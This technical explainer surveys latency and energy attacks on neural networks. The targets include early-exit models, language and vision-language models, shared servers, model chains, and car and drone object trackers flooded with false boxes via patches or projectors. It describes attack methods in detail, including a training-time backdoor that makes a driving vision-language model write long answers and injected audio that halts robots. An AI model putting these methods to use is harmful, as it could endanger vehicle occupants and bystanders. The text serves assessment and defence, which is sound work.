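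Some networks skip layers in the middle instead of stopping early. A small gate before each block of layers computes a score from the previous layer's output, and the network runs the block only if the score is high enough. The ILFO attack (2020) uses the outputs of intermediate layers to estimate how much energy the network will need to process an image, and alters the image to increase it. GradAuto (2022) extends this to networks that also switch off parts of a layer. According to Gu and colleagues' survey, ILFO made these networks do up to 100% of the arithmetic they would otherwise skip, and GradAuto made them do 100% of it on average.

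If a network loses 100% of its saving, it does all the arithmetic it would otherwise skip. For a network that normally saves 20%, this raises the amount of arithmetic by a factor of only 1.25.

Unlike ILFO and GradAuto, EREBA (2022) doesn't need the network's weights. It trains a separate model to estimate the energy an input will use, then searches for inputs with high estimates. The largest increase listed for it in the survey is 2,000%, or a factor of 21. If energy is proportional to arithmetic, the ordinary input must have used less than 5% of the network's full arithmetic. SkipNet, a layer-skipping network that Hong and colleagues tested, saves about half, so an attack could at most double its arithmetic. The 2,000% figure is therefore a poor guide to what an attack would do to a typical network of this kind.

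An attacker may not need to know which method a network uses to save work. Hong and colleagues altered images to slow MSDNet, then gave them to SkipNet, which saves work by a different method. SkipNet's saving fell from about 50% to 32%, so it did 1.36 times as much arithmetic.

A vision transformer cuts an image into patches, for example 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels, and each layer compares every patch with every other. Some versions save work by dropping patches that seem uninformative, such as empty sky. If half the patches remain, the later layers make a quarter of the comparisons and do half of the other arithmetic. An attack that makes the network keep all the patches can therefore multiply the work in those layers by between 2 and 4.

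DeSparsify alters an image so that the network keeps every patch of the image. Gu and colleagues report that this increased the network's arithmetic by 44–100% without changing its prediction. SlowFormer (2024) instead adds an adversarial patch to the image, which pushed three efficient transformers towards their maximum computation. The adversarial patch can cover as little as 2% of the image, about 32 by 32 pixels in an image 224 pixels wide, and the same one works on any image. An attacker could print such a patch more easily than alter every pixel a camera records, but it would still have to work at different distances and angles and in changing light.

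Attackers can also build a slowdown into a network during training. Gu and colleagues describe poisoned early-exit networks that avoid their exits and use more energy in each layer. Engineers can measure the worst case by disabling the exits, gates and patch-dropping and running the complete network. If the chip skips zeros, they have to turn that off too.

### Models that write text or plan actions

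A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token needs another run of the part of the model that writes, called the decoder. If reading the input takes time t₀ and each of n tokens takes time t₁, then:

time to answer = t₀ + n × t₁

Suppose a driving model takes 200 milliseconds to read an image and 30 milliseconds to generate each token (invented figures). A 20-token instruction to slow down for a pedestrian takes 0.8 seconds, during which a car at 14 m/s travels 11 metres. A 300-token answer takes 9.2 seconds, during which the car travels 129 metres, so the instruction comes too late even if it is correct.

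The model stops when it produces an end marker or reaches a maximum length set by the operator. Attacks try to delay the marker, but they cannot stretch the output beyond the maximum, which is often much longer than a normal output. NMTSloth (2022), an attack on translation models, found that 1,370 of 1,455 public models allowed 500 to 600 tokens, far more than a typical translation needs. On a mobile device, its inputs drained over 30 times as much of the battery as normal ones. A lower token limit is an obvious defence.

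An image can have the same effect on a model that describes what a camera sees. Gu and colleagues' survey gives these results:

| Attack | Target | Largest reported effects |
|---|---|---|
| NICGSlowDown (2022) | Image-captioning models | Latency up to 5.8× |
| Verbose Images (2024) | Four vision-language models | Output 7.9× and 8.6× as long on average on two image sets; latency about 2× to 24×, depending on the model |
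| VLMInferSlow, without access to the model's internals | Four vision-language models | Output up to 2.3× as long; latency up to 2.2× |
| VidDoS, one fixed patch for all videos | Three video-language models | Latency over 15× |

VidDoS is the most relevant attack for a device with a camera, because the attacker prepares the patch in advance and needs no computation while the video runs. Verbose Images changes each image separately, which requires control of the image data.

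Gu and colleagues describe another attack, on the vision-language models that some researchers use to plan a car's driving. The attacker plants a backdoor during training that makes the model write an abnormally long answer when a natural-looking reflection appears in the camera image. The long answer delays the plan, though they do not give a figure for the delay. This backdoor could cause harm if triggered only once, just as the car needs a decision, whereas an energy backdoor has to stay active for a long time to drain a battery.

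Vision-language-action models turn camera images and spoken or written instructions into robot movements. Attacks on them can stop the robot without making the model compute longer. FreezeVLA uses one altered image to make a model ignore later instructions, and succeeded in an average of 76.2% of cases across three models. Semantic-DoS inserts a few words into the robot's audio input that sound like a safety warning, and made robots halt in up to 98.3% of cases. In their 2026 survey, Gu and colleagues do not class either as a latency attack, because the studies did not measure longer computation or response times. Of the surveyed attacks on physical machines controlled by such models, only the reflection backdoor meets that standard.

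A timing test would therefore miss these attacks. A robot that halts may also be following its safety rules correctly, so the engineer has to test whether false alarms can keep it halted.

### When many devices share one server

A device that sends hard inputs to a server can also slow down other devices. *GateDrain* (Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues, 2026) studied an image classifier that runs on a Jetson board and answers in 1.30 milliseconds. If the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely classes is under 72 percentage points, the board sends the image to a larger network on a server, which takes 27.4 milliseconds. For example, an image rated 85% cat and 8% dog stays on the board, while one rated 60% cat and 30% dog goes to the server.

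The attack alters the image to narrow the gap. With full knowledge of the board's network, it raised the share of images that went to the server from 46.3% to 99.9%. Weaker attacks also worked:

| What the attacker can do | Share of images sent to the server |
|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary images) | 46% |
| Compute the changes on a different network | 69% |
| Add one fixed pattern to every image | 79% |
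| Make up to 31 tries per image, seeing only whether the board used the server | 88.5% |
| Use full knowledge of the board's network | 99.9% |

An attacker might tell from the response time whether the board used the server, but Gu and colleagues did not test this over a real network. Attackers who can submit any image do not need to alter it, because almost half of the ordinary images already go to the server. If an attacker picks eight of these ordinary images at random, there is a 99% chance that at least one will go to the server.

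The attack reduced the accuracy of the board's network from 73% to 29%. The larger network corrected most of the errors, although its accuracy on the attacked images also fell, from 90.6% to 82.4%.

Average computing time per image only doubled, from 13.9 to 28.7 milliseconds. The larger effect came from the queue. Gu and colleagues simulated 50 clients that each submit one image per second and share a server that can process 36.5 images per second. Normally about 23 images per second reach the server. If half the clients are attackers, the number becomes:

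25 × 0.46 + 25 × 1 = 36.5 images per second

This matches the server's capacity, so small irregularities in the arrivals build up into long queues. The 99th-percentile latency at the server for honest clients' images rose from 166 to 1,737 milliseconds, a factor of 10.5, although the server received only 59% more work. The queue holds at most 64 images, and at 27.4 milliseconds per image, a full queue takes 1.75 seconds to process, which explains why the delay stopped growing there. Once the queue was full, the server rejected further images.

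The factor depends heavily on how busy the server was before the attack. It was 2.7 when all clients together sent 40 images per second instead of 50, and 1.6 when they sent 30. Different arrival patterns at the original load gave factors from 2.3 to 12.8. The simulation used measured processing times but left out network delays, and its server handled one image at a time and could not add machines. Quotas on the server would also change the result.

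The honest clients in this simulation were delayed even though nobody had tampered with their images or software. An assessor who tests one device with its own server connection would miss this delay. An answer that took 1.7 seconds would arrive too late for the car that had 220 milliseconds for its network and post-processing. The car's own computer would still have a less reliable answer after 1.3 milliseconds, so the outcome depends on whether the car is designed to use that answer.

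### Chains of models

Many systems pass the output of one network to several others. In a traffic-monitoring system, for example, a detector may send each person it finds to a face-recognition network and each car to a number-plate reader. Li, Ji and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AESOP* that face recognition in one such system takes about 10 billion operations per person and plate reading 332 billion per car. If an attacker can make the detector report false objects, each false car would therefore add about 32 times as many operations as each false person.

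The AESOP attack exploits this difference. It ranks the possible paths through the chain by how much extra arithmetic an attack could cause, then alters the image so that the detector reports many objects of the kind that triggers the top-ranked path. Li and colleagues tested it on five chains. The increase in arithmetic reached a factor of 2,407 with AESOP, compared with 117 for the best attack that targeted only the detector.

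| Chain | Increase in arithmetic | Increase in latency |
|---|---|---|
| Expressway surveillance | 2,407× | 263× (0.022 to 5.8 s) |
| Wildlife camera | 2,028× | 419× (0.021 to 8.8 s) |
| Smart-home alerts | 870× | 2× (5.7 to 11.7 s) |

The smart-home chain ends in a large language model that already takes most of the time, so extra arithmetic elsewhere adds comparatively little delay. On the traffic chain, false people caused more delay than false cars despite adding less arithmetic, because the system ran the many small face-recognition jobs largely one after another. False cars increased arithmetic by a factor of 983 and latency by a factor of 87, while false people increased arithmetic by a factor of 336 and latency by a factor of 305.

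These factors are weak evidence about real vehicles or cameras. The five chains used untrained or partly trained networks on a desktop graphics card, and their detectors reported around a thousand objects per attacked image. Li and colleagues state that the wildlife chain's energy per image rose from 0.04 to 1,720 joules. Over 8.8 seconds, that averages 195 watts, more than a battery-powered camera in a forest could supply. Such a camera would probably take much longer per image or shut down.

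A version of the traffic chain with fully trained networks gives better evidence. On ten images, the attack cut its speed from 0.578 to 0.006 images per second and raised the number of calls to the plate reader from 6 to 9,315. That is over 900 calls per image, but the standard form of its detector, RT-DETR, has 300 output slots, according to the survey by Gu and colleagues. An assessor would need to know where the other calls came from before applying the result to another system. Even without an attack, this chain needed 1.7 seconds per image, which is too slow for a moving car.

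Li and colleagues halved the chain's speed, from 0.66 to 0.32 images per second, by mixing in only one attacked image per 100. Limiting each queue to 100 items and processing images in batches raised the speed under constant attack to 0.35 images per second, but the system then discarded 97% of the plate-reading requests. The queue cannot distinguish false cars from real ones, so in ordinary traffic it would discard requests for real cars too.

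## Object detection and tracking in vehicles and drones

In the chains of models that AESOP attacked, every false object triggered another run of a network. False objects can also delay processing in a car or drone with only one network, because ordinary software has to process each box that the object detector reports. This software normally takes a few milliseconds per frame. Attacks have added anywhere from a few milliseconds to several seconds, depending mostly on the tracker, the computer and how much of the image the attacker can change.

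### From camera frame to tracked object

A typical perception system processes a frame as follows:

1. The detector network proposes a fixed number of candidate boxes, each with a class, such as "car", and a confidence score. YOLOv5, a widely used detector, proposes 25,200 for an image of 640 by 640 pixels, whether it shows an empty road or a crowd.
2. A filter discards candidates with low confidence. A common threshold is 25%, and about 100 candidates from an ordinary street scene pass it.
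3. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes duplicates. It keeps the candidate with the highest confidence, deletes every other box of the same class that overlaps it too much, and repeats this with the candidates that are left.
4. The tracker predicts where each object from earlier frames should be now and matches the new boxes to these predictions.

NMS measures overlap as the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If one of two 10-by-10 boxes sits 2 units to the right of the other, they share 80 units out of 120, an overlap of 67%. This exceeds a typical limit of 45%, so NMS treats the boxes as the same object and deletes the one with the lower confidence score.

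The network takes the same time for every image, but the steps after it take longer when there are more candidate boxes. The number of comparisons in non-maximum suppression (NMS) grows with the square of the number of candidates. The tracker compares every remaining box with every track, and the time it needs to pick the best matches can grow with the cube of the number of boxes or tracks. An attacker can therefore slow these steps by altering the image so that thousands of candidates pass the confidence filter.

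### Why 36,000 times the comparisons took 18 times as long

If n candidates pass the filter, non-maximum suppression (NMS) has at most n(n − 1)/2 pairs to compare. Xia and colleagues altered driving images with an attack called Groundswell, which raised the number of candidates from 101 to 19,000 and the maximum number of pairs from about 5,000 to 180 million. On a desktop RTX 3090 graphics card, however, the time for NMS rose only from 1.7 to 30.7 milliseconds, and the time for the whole detector from 15.2 to 41.4 milliseconds.

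Much of the explanation is fixed overhead. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Overload*, found that NMS takes roughly constant time for small numbers of candidates, because starting the work on the GPU takes longer than the work itself. Above some number, which depends on the GPU, the time grows with the square. A formula with both parts, fitted to the two Groundswell measurements, is:

NMS time ≈ 1.7 + 29 × (n / 19,000)² milliseconds

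For 101 candidates, the second part is less than a thousandth of a millisecond, so nearly all of the original 1.7 milliseconds was overhead. The two parts become equal at about 4,600 candidates. For 6,400 candidates, the formula predicts 5.0 milliseconds, and Xia and colleagues measured 5.2 milliseconds when they attacked a newer detector, YOLOv8. The 180 million comparisons fit into 29 milliseconds because a GPU makes many at once and each needs only a few operations.

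NMS's small share of the total time explains the rest. The other stages took 13.5 milliseconds before the attack, and extra candidates do not slow them. Adding 13.5 to 30.7 gives 44.2 milliseconds, slightly more than the measured total, so the timings probably varied a little between runs. The paper's text gives the overall increase as about 250%, but its measurements show 172%.

At 41.4 milliseconds per frame, the detector would have to skip about one in five frames from a camera that captures a frame every 33 milliseconds. This is tolerable in a car that has 220 milliseconds for its network and post-processing.

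### Hiding the flood or making it larger

Phantom Sponges, an attack that Shapira and colleagues published in 2023, uses one fixed pattern that can be added to any image to flood non-maximum suppression (NMS) with candidate boxes. The pattern is also meant to preserve the detector's boxes around real objects so that nobody notices the attack, but these two aims conflict. Groundswell has the same aims but takes less computation to prepare. It leaves a band across the middle of the image unaltered because the middle 30% of a driving image contains about 71% of the objects.

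Preserving the real boxes makes the attack weaker. The fastest-growing version of Groundswell produced 19,000 candidates but left only 18% of the original objects detectable. A more careful version preserved 64% but produced only 13,000 candidates, and the total time was 24 milliseconds, which is within the frame interval. On the same card, Phantom Sponges preserved 63% of objects with a total time of 25 milliseconds. Xia and colleagues suggest putting the pattern on a sticker over the lens or projecting it in front of the car, but they tested it only by altering recorded images.

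Overload does not try to preserve the real boxes. Chen and colleagues measured that increasing the number of boxes entering non-maximum suppression (NMS) could raise its running time about 20-fold, while increasing the number that survive it could at most double the time. Their attack therefore raises the confidence of as many candidates as possible, regardless of where the boxes lie. It divides the image into a grid and concentrates on cells that still have few objects. Preparing 16 images took about three minutes on a data-centre GPU, which is too slow for an attacker to do this to live video.

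They ran the attack on a Jetson NX embedded board with 1,000 ordinary photographs. YOLOv5s, a small version of the detector, normally took 16.4 milliseconds at the median and took 217.8 under attack. The smallest version went from 11.5 to 128.9. When they processed the images one after another and compared several GPUs, they obtained these average times per image for YOLOv5s:

| Processor | Ordinary images | Attacked images | Factor |
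|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 (data centre) | 16 ms | 54 ms | 3.4 |
| Nvidia A10 (data centre) | 14 ms | 52 ms | 3.7 |
| Nvidia 1080 Ti (desktop) | 11 ms | 62 ms | 5.6 |
| Nvidia Jetson NX (embedded) | 23 ms | 230 ms | 10 |

The Jetson is about half as fast as the desktop card on ordinary images, but nearly four times slower under attack. Testing a board only on ordinary images would therefore reveal little about how badly it slows down under attack.

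The quadratic formula also fits the Jetson poorly. With the smallest detector, one attacked image with about 12,000 candidates took 23 milliseconds and another with 22,000 took 129. After subtracting the normal running time, the second delay is ten times the first, while the formula predicts three and a half times. The board's limited memory may be the cause, but the timings do not establish that. A later re-evaluation, EVADE, found that several NMS attacks lose most of their effect on other hardware and model formats.

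Ten times the latency can do more harm than the missed deadline suggests. The car that recognised an obstacle at 80 metres had 520 milliseconds before it had to brake, including 220 for its network and post-processing. If every frame takes 230 milliseconds, processing overruns by just 10. But the car now also gets a new result only every 230 milliseconds, which lengthens the wait for the next frame and for the two more frames that its tracker needs. With the unchanged 200 milliseconds for planning and brake pressure, the delays add up to:

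230 + 2 × 230 + 200 + 230 = 1,120 ms

At 30 m/s, the car covers 34 metres in that time and reaches the obstacle at about 16 m/s. If the tracker confirms objects after a fixed number of frames, the confirmation time depends on the frame rate, which the attack affects.

The detector's accuracy fell to almost nothing under overload, so a car that monitors the number or plausibility of its detections could notice the attack at once, but this would not restore the missing results.

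### How false objects stay in the tracker

Many detectors limit how many boxes they pass to the tracker, for example to the 300 with the highest confidence scores. This caps the tracker's input from each frame, but the tracker also stores tracks of objects from earlier frames. If a pedestrian walks behind a van, the tracker commonly keeps the pedestrian's track for 30 frames, or one second at 30 frames per second, so that it can match the track to the same person on the other side.

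An attacker can use this memory to build up a large pool of false tracks. Suppose the detector passes on at most 100 boxes per frame and the tracker starts a track for every box it cannot match. If the attacker fills this limit with false boxes that appear in new places each time, none of them matches an existing track, and each frame adds 100 tracks. After 30 frames, the pool holds 3,000 tracks, and the tracker has to compare each of the 100 new boxes with all of them. That makes 300,000 pairs per frame, compared with 100 pairs for ten real objects.

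*SlowTrack* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack based on this principle. Trackers usually accept an object only after seeing it in a few frames in a row, so the attack has to show false objects for longer than in the example. It divides the image into regions and makes false objects appear in one region until the tracker accepts them, then moves to the next. Just before the tracker would delete the first group, the attack makes those objects reappear briefly, which restarts their time limit.

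The researchers tested four combinations of detector and tracker on recorded videos of streets and pedestrians, using three desktop GPUs. They assumed the attacker knows the detector's weights and can alter every frame. On average, the tracking stage took about 450 times as long as normal, but the whole pipeline took only about 29 times as long because the detector's time hardly changed. Averaging their results for the earlier attacks in the same way gives a factor of about 18 for Overload and 10 for Phantom Sponges.

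The times below are for pedestrian videos on an RTX 2080 Ti. The normal times follow from the increases that Ma and colleagues report.

| Tracking system | Normal (calculated) | Phantom Sponges | Overload | SlowTrack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SORT with YOLOv5 | 21 ms | 199 ms | 411 ms | 1,082 ms |
| FairMOT | 44 ms | 359 ms | 914 ms | 1,731 ms |
| ByteTrack | about 60 ms | 188 ms | 427 ms | 621 ms |
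| BoT-SORT | 156 ms | 2,460 ms | 3,195 ms | 4,101 ms |

The SlowTrack attack slowed SORT, the simplest tracker, the most in relative terms. BoT-SORT had the longest delays, and even without the attack it was too slow for a camera running at 30 frames per second.

### The simulated crashes

Ma and colleagues tested whether such delays cause accidents by inserting them into Baidu Apollo, a complete driving system, in the LGSVL driving simulator. In one scenario another vehicle changed lanes, and in the other the car approached a junction with a stop sign. They ran each combination of tracker, attack and scenario ten times. The car never crashed without an attack. With SlowTrack's delays it crashed in 95% of runs, compared with 41% for Overload and 20% for Phantom Sponges, two earlier attacks. The paper's introduction gives 70% for SlowTrack, but the detailed results support 95%.

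With SORT, the crash rate rose with the latency listed in the table. It was 15% under Phantom Sponges (about 0.2 seconds), 35% under Overload (about 0.4 seconds) and 95% under SlowTrack (about 1.1 seconds). Other trackers do not fit this pattern. BoT-SORT took 3.2 seconds per frame under Overload, yet the car crashed in only half of those runs, so it is hard to tell how much delay the simulated car received in each case.

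Ten runs also give only a rough estimate of the crash rate. Even if all ten end in a crash, the true rate could be as low as 74% at 95% confidence. A larger weakness is that the simulated car received late results but did not process the altered images. On a real road, the false objects might make the car brake before the delay mattered. An unnecessary emergency stop on a motorway is also dangerous, but it is a different hazard from failing to stop.

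### Detectors that do not need NMS

Some newer detectors, including YOLOv10, YOLO26 and RT-DETR, are trained to produce one box per object, so they don't need non-maximum suppression (NMS) to remove duplicates. An attack therefore cannot slow them through NMS, but they still pass their boxes to a tracker.

TrackFlood, an attack by Gu and colleagues, uses these detectors to flood the tracker with false boxes. It also spreads the boxes apart, because the tracker could merge a tight cluster into a single track. The researchers tested the attack with real driving footage on a Jetson AGX Orin. They trained one fixed pattern for each detector and applied it to frames not used in training. The detectors' own running time stayed within 1% of normal throughout.

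In the main test, the pattern could change each colour value of a pixel by at most 8 of its 255 brightness levels, which a person would hardly notice. In a separate stress test, the limit was 32 levels. The results for YOLOv10 with a deadline of 33 milliseconds were:

| Tracker | Up to 8 levels: time and deadlines missed | Up to 32 levels: time and deadlines missed |
|---|---|---|
| ByteTrack | 1.5×, none | 6.9×, 62% |
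| OC-SORT | 2.1×, none | 13.5×, all |
| DeepOCSORT | 2.1×, none | 13.2×, all |
| BoT-SORT without motion compensation | 1.6×, none | 8.2×, 95% |
| BoT-SORT with motion compensation | 1.1×, 12% | 3.3×, all |

With the barely visible pattern, only one tracker, BoT-SORT, missed any deadlines. It can compare whole images to correct for camera movement, which takes 12 to 21 milliseconds regardless of the number of boxes. BoT-SORT already missed 7% of deadlines with a weaker pattern that raised its total time by just 1%, so the attack probably wasn't the main cause of most of its misses. The correction also makes the attack look milder than it is. In a paired test, the same flood of boxes made BoT-SORT's tracking stage 3.1 times slower without the correction and 1.2 times slower with it.

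The factor of 13.5 applies only to one detector in the stress test. With YOLO26, the same limit of 32 levels increased ByteTrack's total time by a factor of 3.1 and caused no missed deadlines. RT-DETR's total time rose by a factor of 1.9 with the same tracker, and it missed 26% of deadlines.

Results for RT-DETR show why tracking time and total time need separate figures. On a set of crowded frames, one barely visible pattern raised the detector's output from 23 to 65 boxes per frame. The tracker's time rose by a factor of 2.2, from 3.1 to 6.8 milliseconds, but the total rose by only 22% because the network accounted for most of the total. Another pattern, trained to the same limit, produced 37 boxes per frame on the same frames and raised the total by 9%. The effect of a single trained pattern is therefore a poor estimate of the effect of the strongest one.

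These totals assume that the board finishes tracking one frame before it starts detecting objects in the next. If it does both at once, the longer stage determines the frame rate. A modest slowdown of the tracker would then not lower the frame rate, while a severe one could reduce it by nearly the tracker's slowdown factor. Many of the false objects in TrackFlood were chairs, umbrellas and other things that a car does not need to follow. A car that discards these classes before tracking would have fewer false objects to track, though Gu and colleagues did not test an attack limited to road users.

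### Lidar and data from other vehicles

A lidar produces a cloud of measured points, not an image. Many lidar detectors also propose overlapping boxes and filter them with non-maximum suppression (NMS), so an attacker could similarly overload them with boxes. SlowLiDAR (Liu and colleagues, 2023) moves or adds points to make such detectors run longer. The test altered the digital data directly. *Investigating Physical Latency Attacks against Camera-based Perception*, by Muller, Song and colleagues, compares latency attacks and lists SlowLiDAR as neither carried out physically nor tested on a complete system with tracking. In traffic, an attacker would have to place real objects or fire laser pulses that produce the required points.

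Vehicles can also share sensor data by radio, so that one car can detect a pedestrian whom only another car can see. CP-FREEZER, a 2025 attack, sends manipulated data through these messages to slow the receiving car's perception. The attacker can send exact values without altering anything in front of the victim's camera, so lighting cannot spoil the attack as it can with a printed or projected pattern. The reported delays exceed 3 seconds per frame on a vehicle testbed. A car that can still brake using its own sensors when shared data arrives late would be much less exposed than one that waits to combine its own data with the shared data.

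### Patterns from a projector

Changing every pixel of a camera image requires access to the camera or its software, and someone with that access could switch the camera off. Using a projector doesn't require this access, but it can only put patterns on surfaces such as walls, roads and parked cars, not on the sky, and daylight makes those patterns less visible.

In *SlowPerception*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested their attack in two car parks, using a projector that cost about $500. They filmed the scene from the position of a car making a U-turn or a left turn, then timed how long trackers took to process the recordings on three desktop GPUs. Under attack, processing took an average of 2.5 seconds per frame, and averages ranged from 0.8 to 5.7 seconds depending on the tracker, scene and computer. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) accounted for about 2 milliseconds of this.

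The same projector produced much shorter delays with the older attacks, about 0.25 seconds with Phantom Sponges and 0.28 with SlowTrack. SlowTrack divides the image into regions and uses one at a time, which leaves most of the surface unused when a projector can reach only part of the scene. SlowPerception uses the whole surface for every pattern and varies the shape of the false boxes instead. A tall, narrow box does not match the track of a wide, flat one in the same place, so the tracker starts a new track.

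The tracker also reports few of these false tracks to the rest of the car, because it must first detect an object several times in a row, and the patterns change before that happens. In a digital test, the tracker held about 2,400 tracks but reported only four on average, compared with 13 with SlowTrack's strategy. Fewer false objects could therefore make the car stop before the delay takes effect.

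In simulations at 25 to 35 mph, the delays from SlowPerception led to a collision or a missed stop sign in 97% of runs, compared with about 3% for the projected version of SlowTrack. The simulations used the delays for the fastest tracker, OC-SORT, which were roughly 0.8 to 1.1 seconds for SlowPerception and 0.15 to 0.24 seconds for SlowTrack. SlowTrack caused crashes in nearly all digital tests but almost none with a projector, because the projected attack caused a shorter delay.

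The attacker has to know which detector the car uses. A pattern made for YOLOv5 left the older YOLOv3 and YOLOv4 running in under 30 milliseconds. A pattern trained on all three slowed each to at least 3 seconds, so an attacker who can guess a short list of likely detectors may still succeed. That test altered recorded images digitally instead of using the projector.

DetStorm, an attack by Muller and colleagues, adjusts its pattern as the scene changes. The attacker prepares patterns for 119 kinds of surface, such as road, building and car. During the attack, a camera films the scene, a laptop divides the image into these surfaces, and a projector casts the matching pattern onto each. The laptop made 22 to 30 updates a second.

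The researchers carried out 34 attacks around a real autonomous vehicle in residential and commercial areas, 15 of them in daytime. A person drove the car while its camera recorded. The researchers later measured the delays by replaying the recordings with the car parked, which also let them compare different computers.

| Computer | Normal | Average under attack | Longest under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
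| Jetson Nano | 0.13 s | 7.2 s | 8.1 s |
| Jetson TX2 | 0.11 s | 3.2 s | 6.1 s |
| RTX 2080 Ti (the vehicle's own type) | 0.06 s | 1.8 s | 3.0 s |
| RTX 3070 | 0.03 s | 0.18 s | 0.60 s |
| RTX 3080 | 0.01 s | 0.17 s | 0.56 s |

A car moving at 14 m/s would travel about 25 metres during the average delay on the vehicle's own type of GPU, and 2.4 metres on the newer RTX 3080. The ratios are approximate because the normal times come from a public set of driving images, not from the same streets. The difference between the two cards is still about tenfold, far more than expected from their ordinary speeds, and Muller and colleagues link it to how efficiently each card uses its memory.

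In a separate simulation with Autoware, an open-source driving system, delays of 0.27 seconds or more led to collisions. The experiments with the real vehicle did not test whether delays led to collisions, because the late results never reached its brakes.

### Flipped bits in the detector

An attacker who can change the detector's stored weights does not need to alter the scene. Row-Hammer, the memory weakness behind the EOS attack on spiking networks, can flip single bits. A detector adds the same bias to the confidence score at every position of a grid. The finest grid in YOLOv5 has 80 × 80 positions, so one flipped bit in a bias can affect 6,400 candidates.

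The network converts a raw score x into a confidence of 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Suppose the raw score for empty road is −5 and comes entirely from the bias. The confidence is then 0.7%, and the filter discards the candidate. If a flipped bit turns the −5 into +5, the confidence becomes 99.3% at all 6,400 positions. YOLOv5 also requires a high score for some class, so the attacker would have to flip at least one more bit.

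The formula for the RTX 3090 predicts that 6,400 candidates add about 3 milliseconds to NMS and that all 25,200 would add about 51. The delay would recur on every frame until the device reloaded its weights. This is a calculation from the detector's design, not a measured attack, and none of the camera studies described here used bit flips. Engineers can measure the delay without corrupting memory if they feed the largest possible number of candidates into NMS and the tracker on the real board.

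### Where the camera attacks were tested

The tests differ in how the altered image was made, which computer processed it and whether anyone examined the effect on driving:

| Attack | Altered images | Computer | Effect on driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groundswell | Recorded driving images, changed digitally | Desktop GPUs | Not tested |
| Overload | Ordinary photographs, changed digitally | Jetson NX and other GPUs | Simulated in the SlowTrack study |
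| SlowTrack | Recorded video, changed digitally | Desktop GPUs | Simulated with inserted delays |
| TrackFlood | Recorded driving images, changed digitally | Jetson AGX Orin | Not tested |
| SlowPerception | Projector in car parks, filmed | Desktop GPUs | Simulated with inserted delays |
| DetStorm | Projector, filmed from a real vehicle | Five GPUs, including two Jetson boards | Simulated with Autoware |

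None of these studies tested a drone. Muller and colleagues list drones among the machines that rely on detection and tracking, and Ma and colleagues suggest that an attacker could use a drone to carry the projector. The results from Jetson boards are the most relevant to drones, which carry the same kind of computer.

A drone that brakes at 5 m/s², senses obstacles 2 metres ahead and finishes one frame before starting the next has a reaction time of 46 milliseconds at the Jetson NX's normal 23 milliseconds per image. The safe-speed formula then gives a limit of 4.2 m/s. Under Overload's 230 milliseconds per image, the reaction time becomes 460 milliseconds. At 4.2 m/s, the drone would travel 1.95 metres in that time and hit the obstacle almost as soon as it began to brake. If it could sense 10 metres ahead and flew at the corresponding limit of 9.8 m/s, it would still hit the obstacle at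 about 6 m/s.

Flight could make a projected attack harder, because the view changes quickly as a drone turns and climbs, and a projector on the ground may light only a small part of it. It could also make an attack easier, because a constantly moving camera is a good reason to choose a tracker with motion compensation, and that correction alone used up to two-thirds of a 33-millisecond deadline on the Jetson AGX Orin. The risk to the 27-gram drones is even harder to judge, because their milliwatt processors differ greatly from every computer in the table. Their designers would need to time NMS and any tracker on the drone's own chip with the maximum number of boxes.

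## Judging whether a reported attack would disable a deployed device

Attack papers usually report how much the attack slowed one stage on the researchers' own computer. To judge whether a particular device would miss a deadline or run out of energy early, an assessor also needs to know the deadline, how long the whole pipeline normally takes, and what share of that time the attacked stage uses. Gu and colleagues observe in their survey that few attack papers report these figures.

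### From a slower stage to a missed deadline

Suppose a pipeline normally takes time T per frame and one stage accounts for a share f of it. If an attack makes that stage A times slower, the stage takes fAT while the others still take (1 − f)T. The whole pipeline therefore slows down by a factor of

1 + f(A − 1)

It misses a deadline D only if this factor is larger than D/T, which means

A > 1 + (D/T − 1)/f

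Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) report measurements in *TrackShield* to which this can be applied. They ran an object detector and the tracker ByteTrack on a Jetson AGX Orin and gave them video altered by the SlowTrack attack. With no defence, the attack increased tracking time from 3.27 to 139.9 milliseconds per frame, so A is about 43. The whole pipeline took 4.48 times as long as normal. If the extra 136.6 milliseconds of tracking account for all of that increase, the pipeline normally takes about 39 milliseconds per frame, of which tracking is 8.3%, and takes about 176 milliseconds under attack.

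For a deadline of 50 milliseconds, the formula gives

1 + (50/39.3 − 1)/0.083 ≈ 4.3

Slowing the tracker by a factor of 4.3 is enough to miss the deadline. The attack slowed it by ten times that factor, and every attacked frame in the test was late. The stage times give the same threshold, since the other stages need 36 milliseconds, which leaves 14 milliseconds for a tracker that normally takes 3.27.

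The verdict on the same attack changes with the deadline:

| Deadline per frame | Tracker slowdown needed to miss it | Result of the measured 43-fold slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| 33 ms | None, because the pipeline normally takes 39 ms | Missed with or without an attack |
| 50 ms | 4.3× | Missed |
| 80 ms | 13× | Missed |
| 100 ms | 20× | Missed |
| 200 ms | 50× | Met |

The 80-millisecond row is for the car that recognised an obstacle at 80 metres. Planning and building brake pressure take 200 of its 520 milliseconds, leaving 320 for the four frame times it needs if it processes one frame at a time. At 176 milliseconds per frame, the total delay is 904 milliseconds, and the car hits the obstacle at about 13 m/s.

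The normal time T should be measured under the worst conditions expected in ordinary use. The researchers fixed the board's clock speed, so heat could not lower it. If heat made every stage 15% slower, the pipeline would take 45 milliseconds even without an attack, and an attack would only need to slow the tracker by a factor of 2.3 to make the pipeline miss its 50-millisecond deadline.

### Where the formula can mislead

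False boxes usually slow down both non-maximum suppression (NMS) and the tracker, so the engineer adds a term f(A − 1) for each affected stage. The remaining runs in *TrackShield* fit best if the attack added about 3 milliseconds outside the tracker. The normal pipeline time would then be closer to 40 milliseconds and the attacked time closer to 180, but the verdicts in the table would stay the same.

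The formula also assumes that the stages run one after another and that no work piles up between frames or between users. It would have badly underestimated the delay from the GateDrain attack, in which 59% more work at a shared server made the slowest answers about ten times slower. Where work can pile up, an assessor has to measure or simulate the queue.

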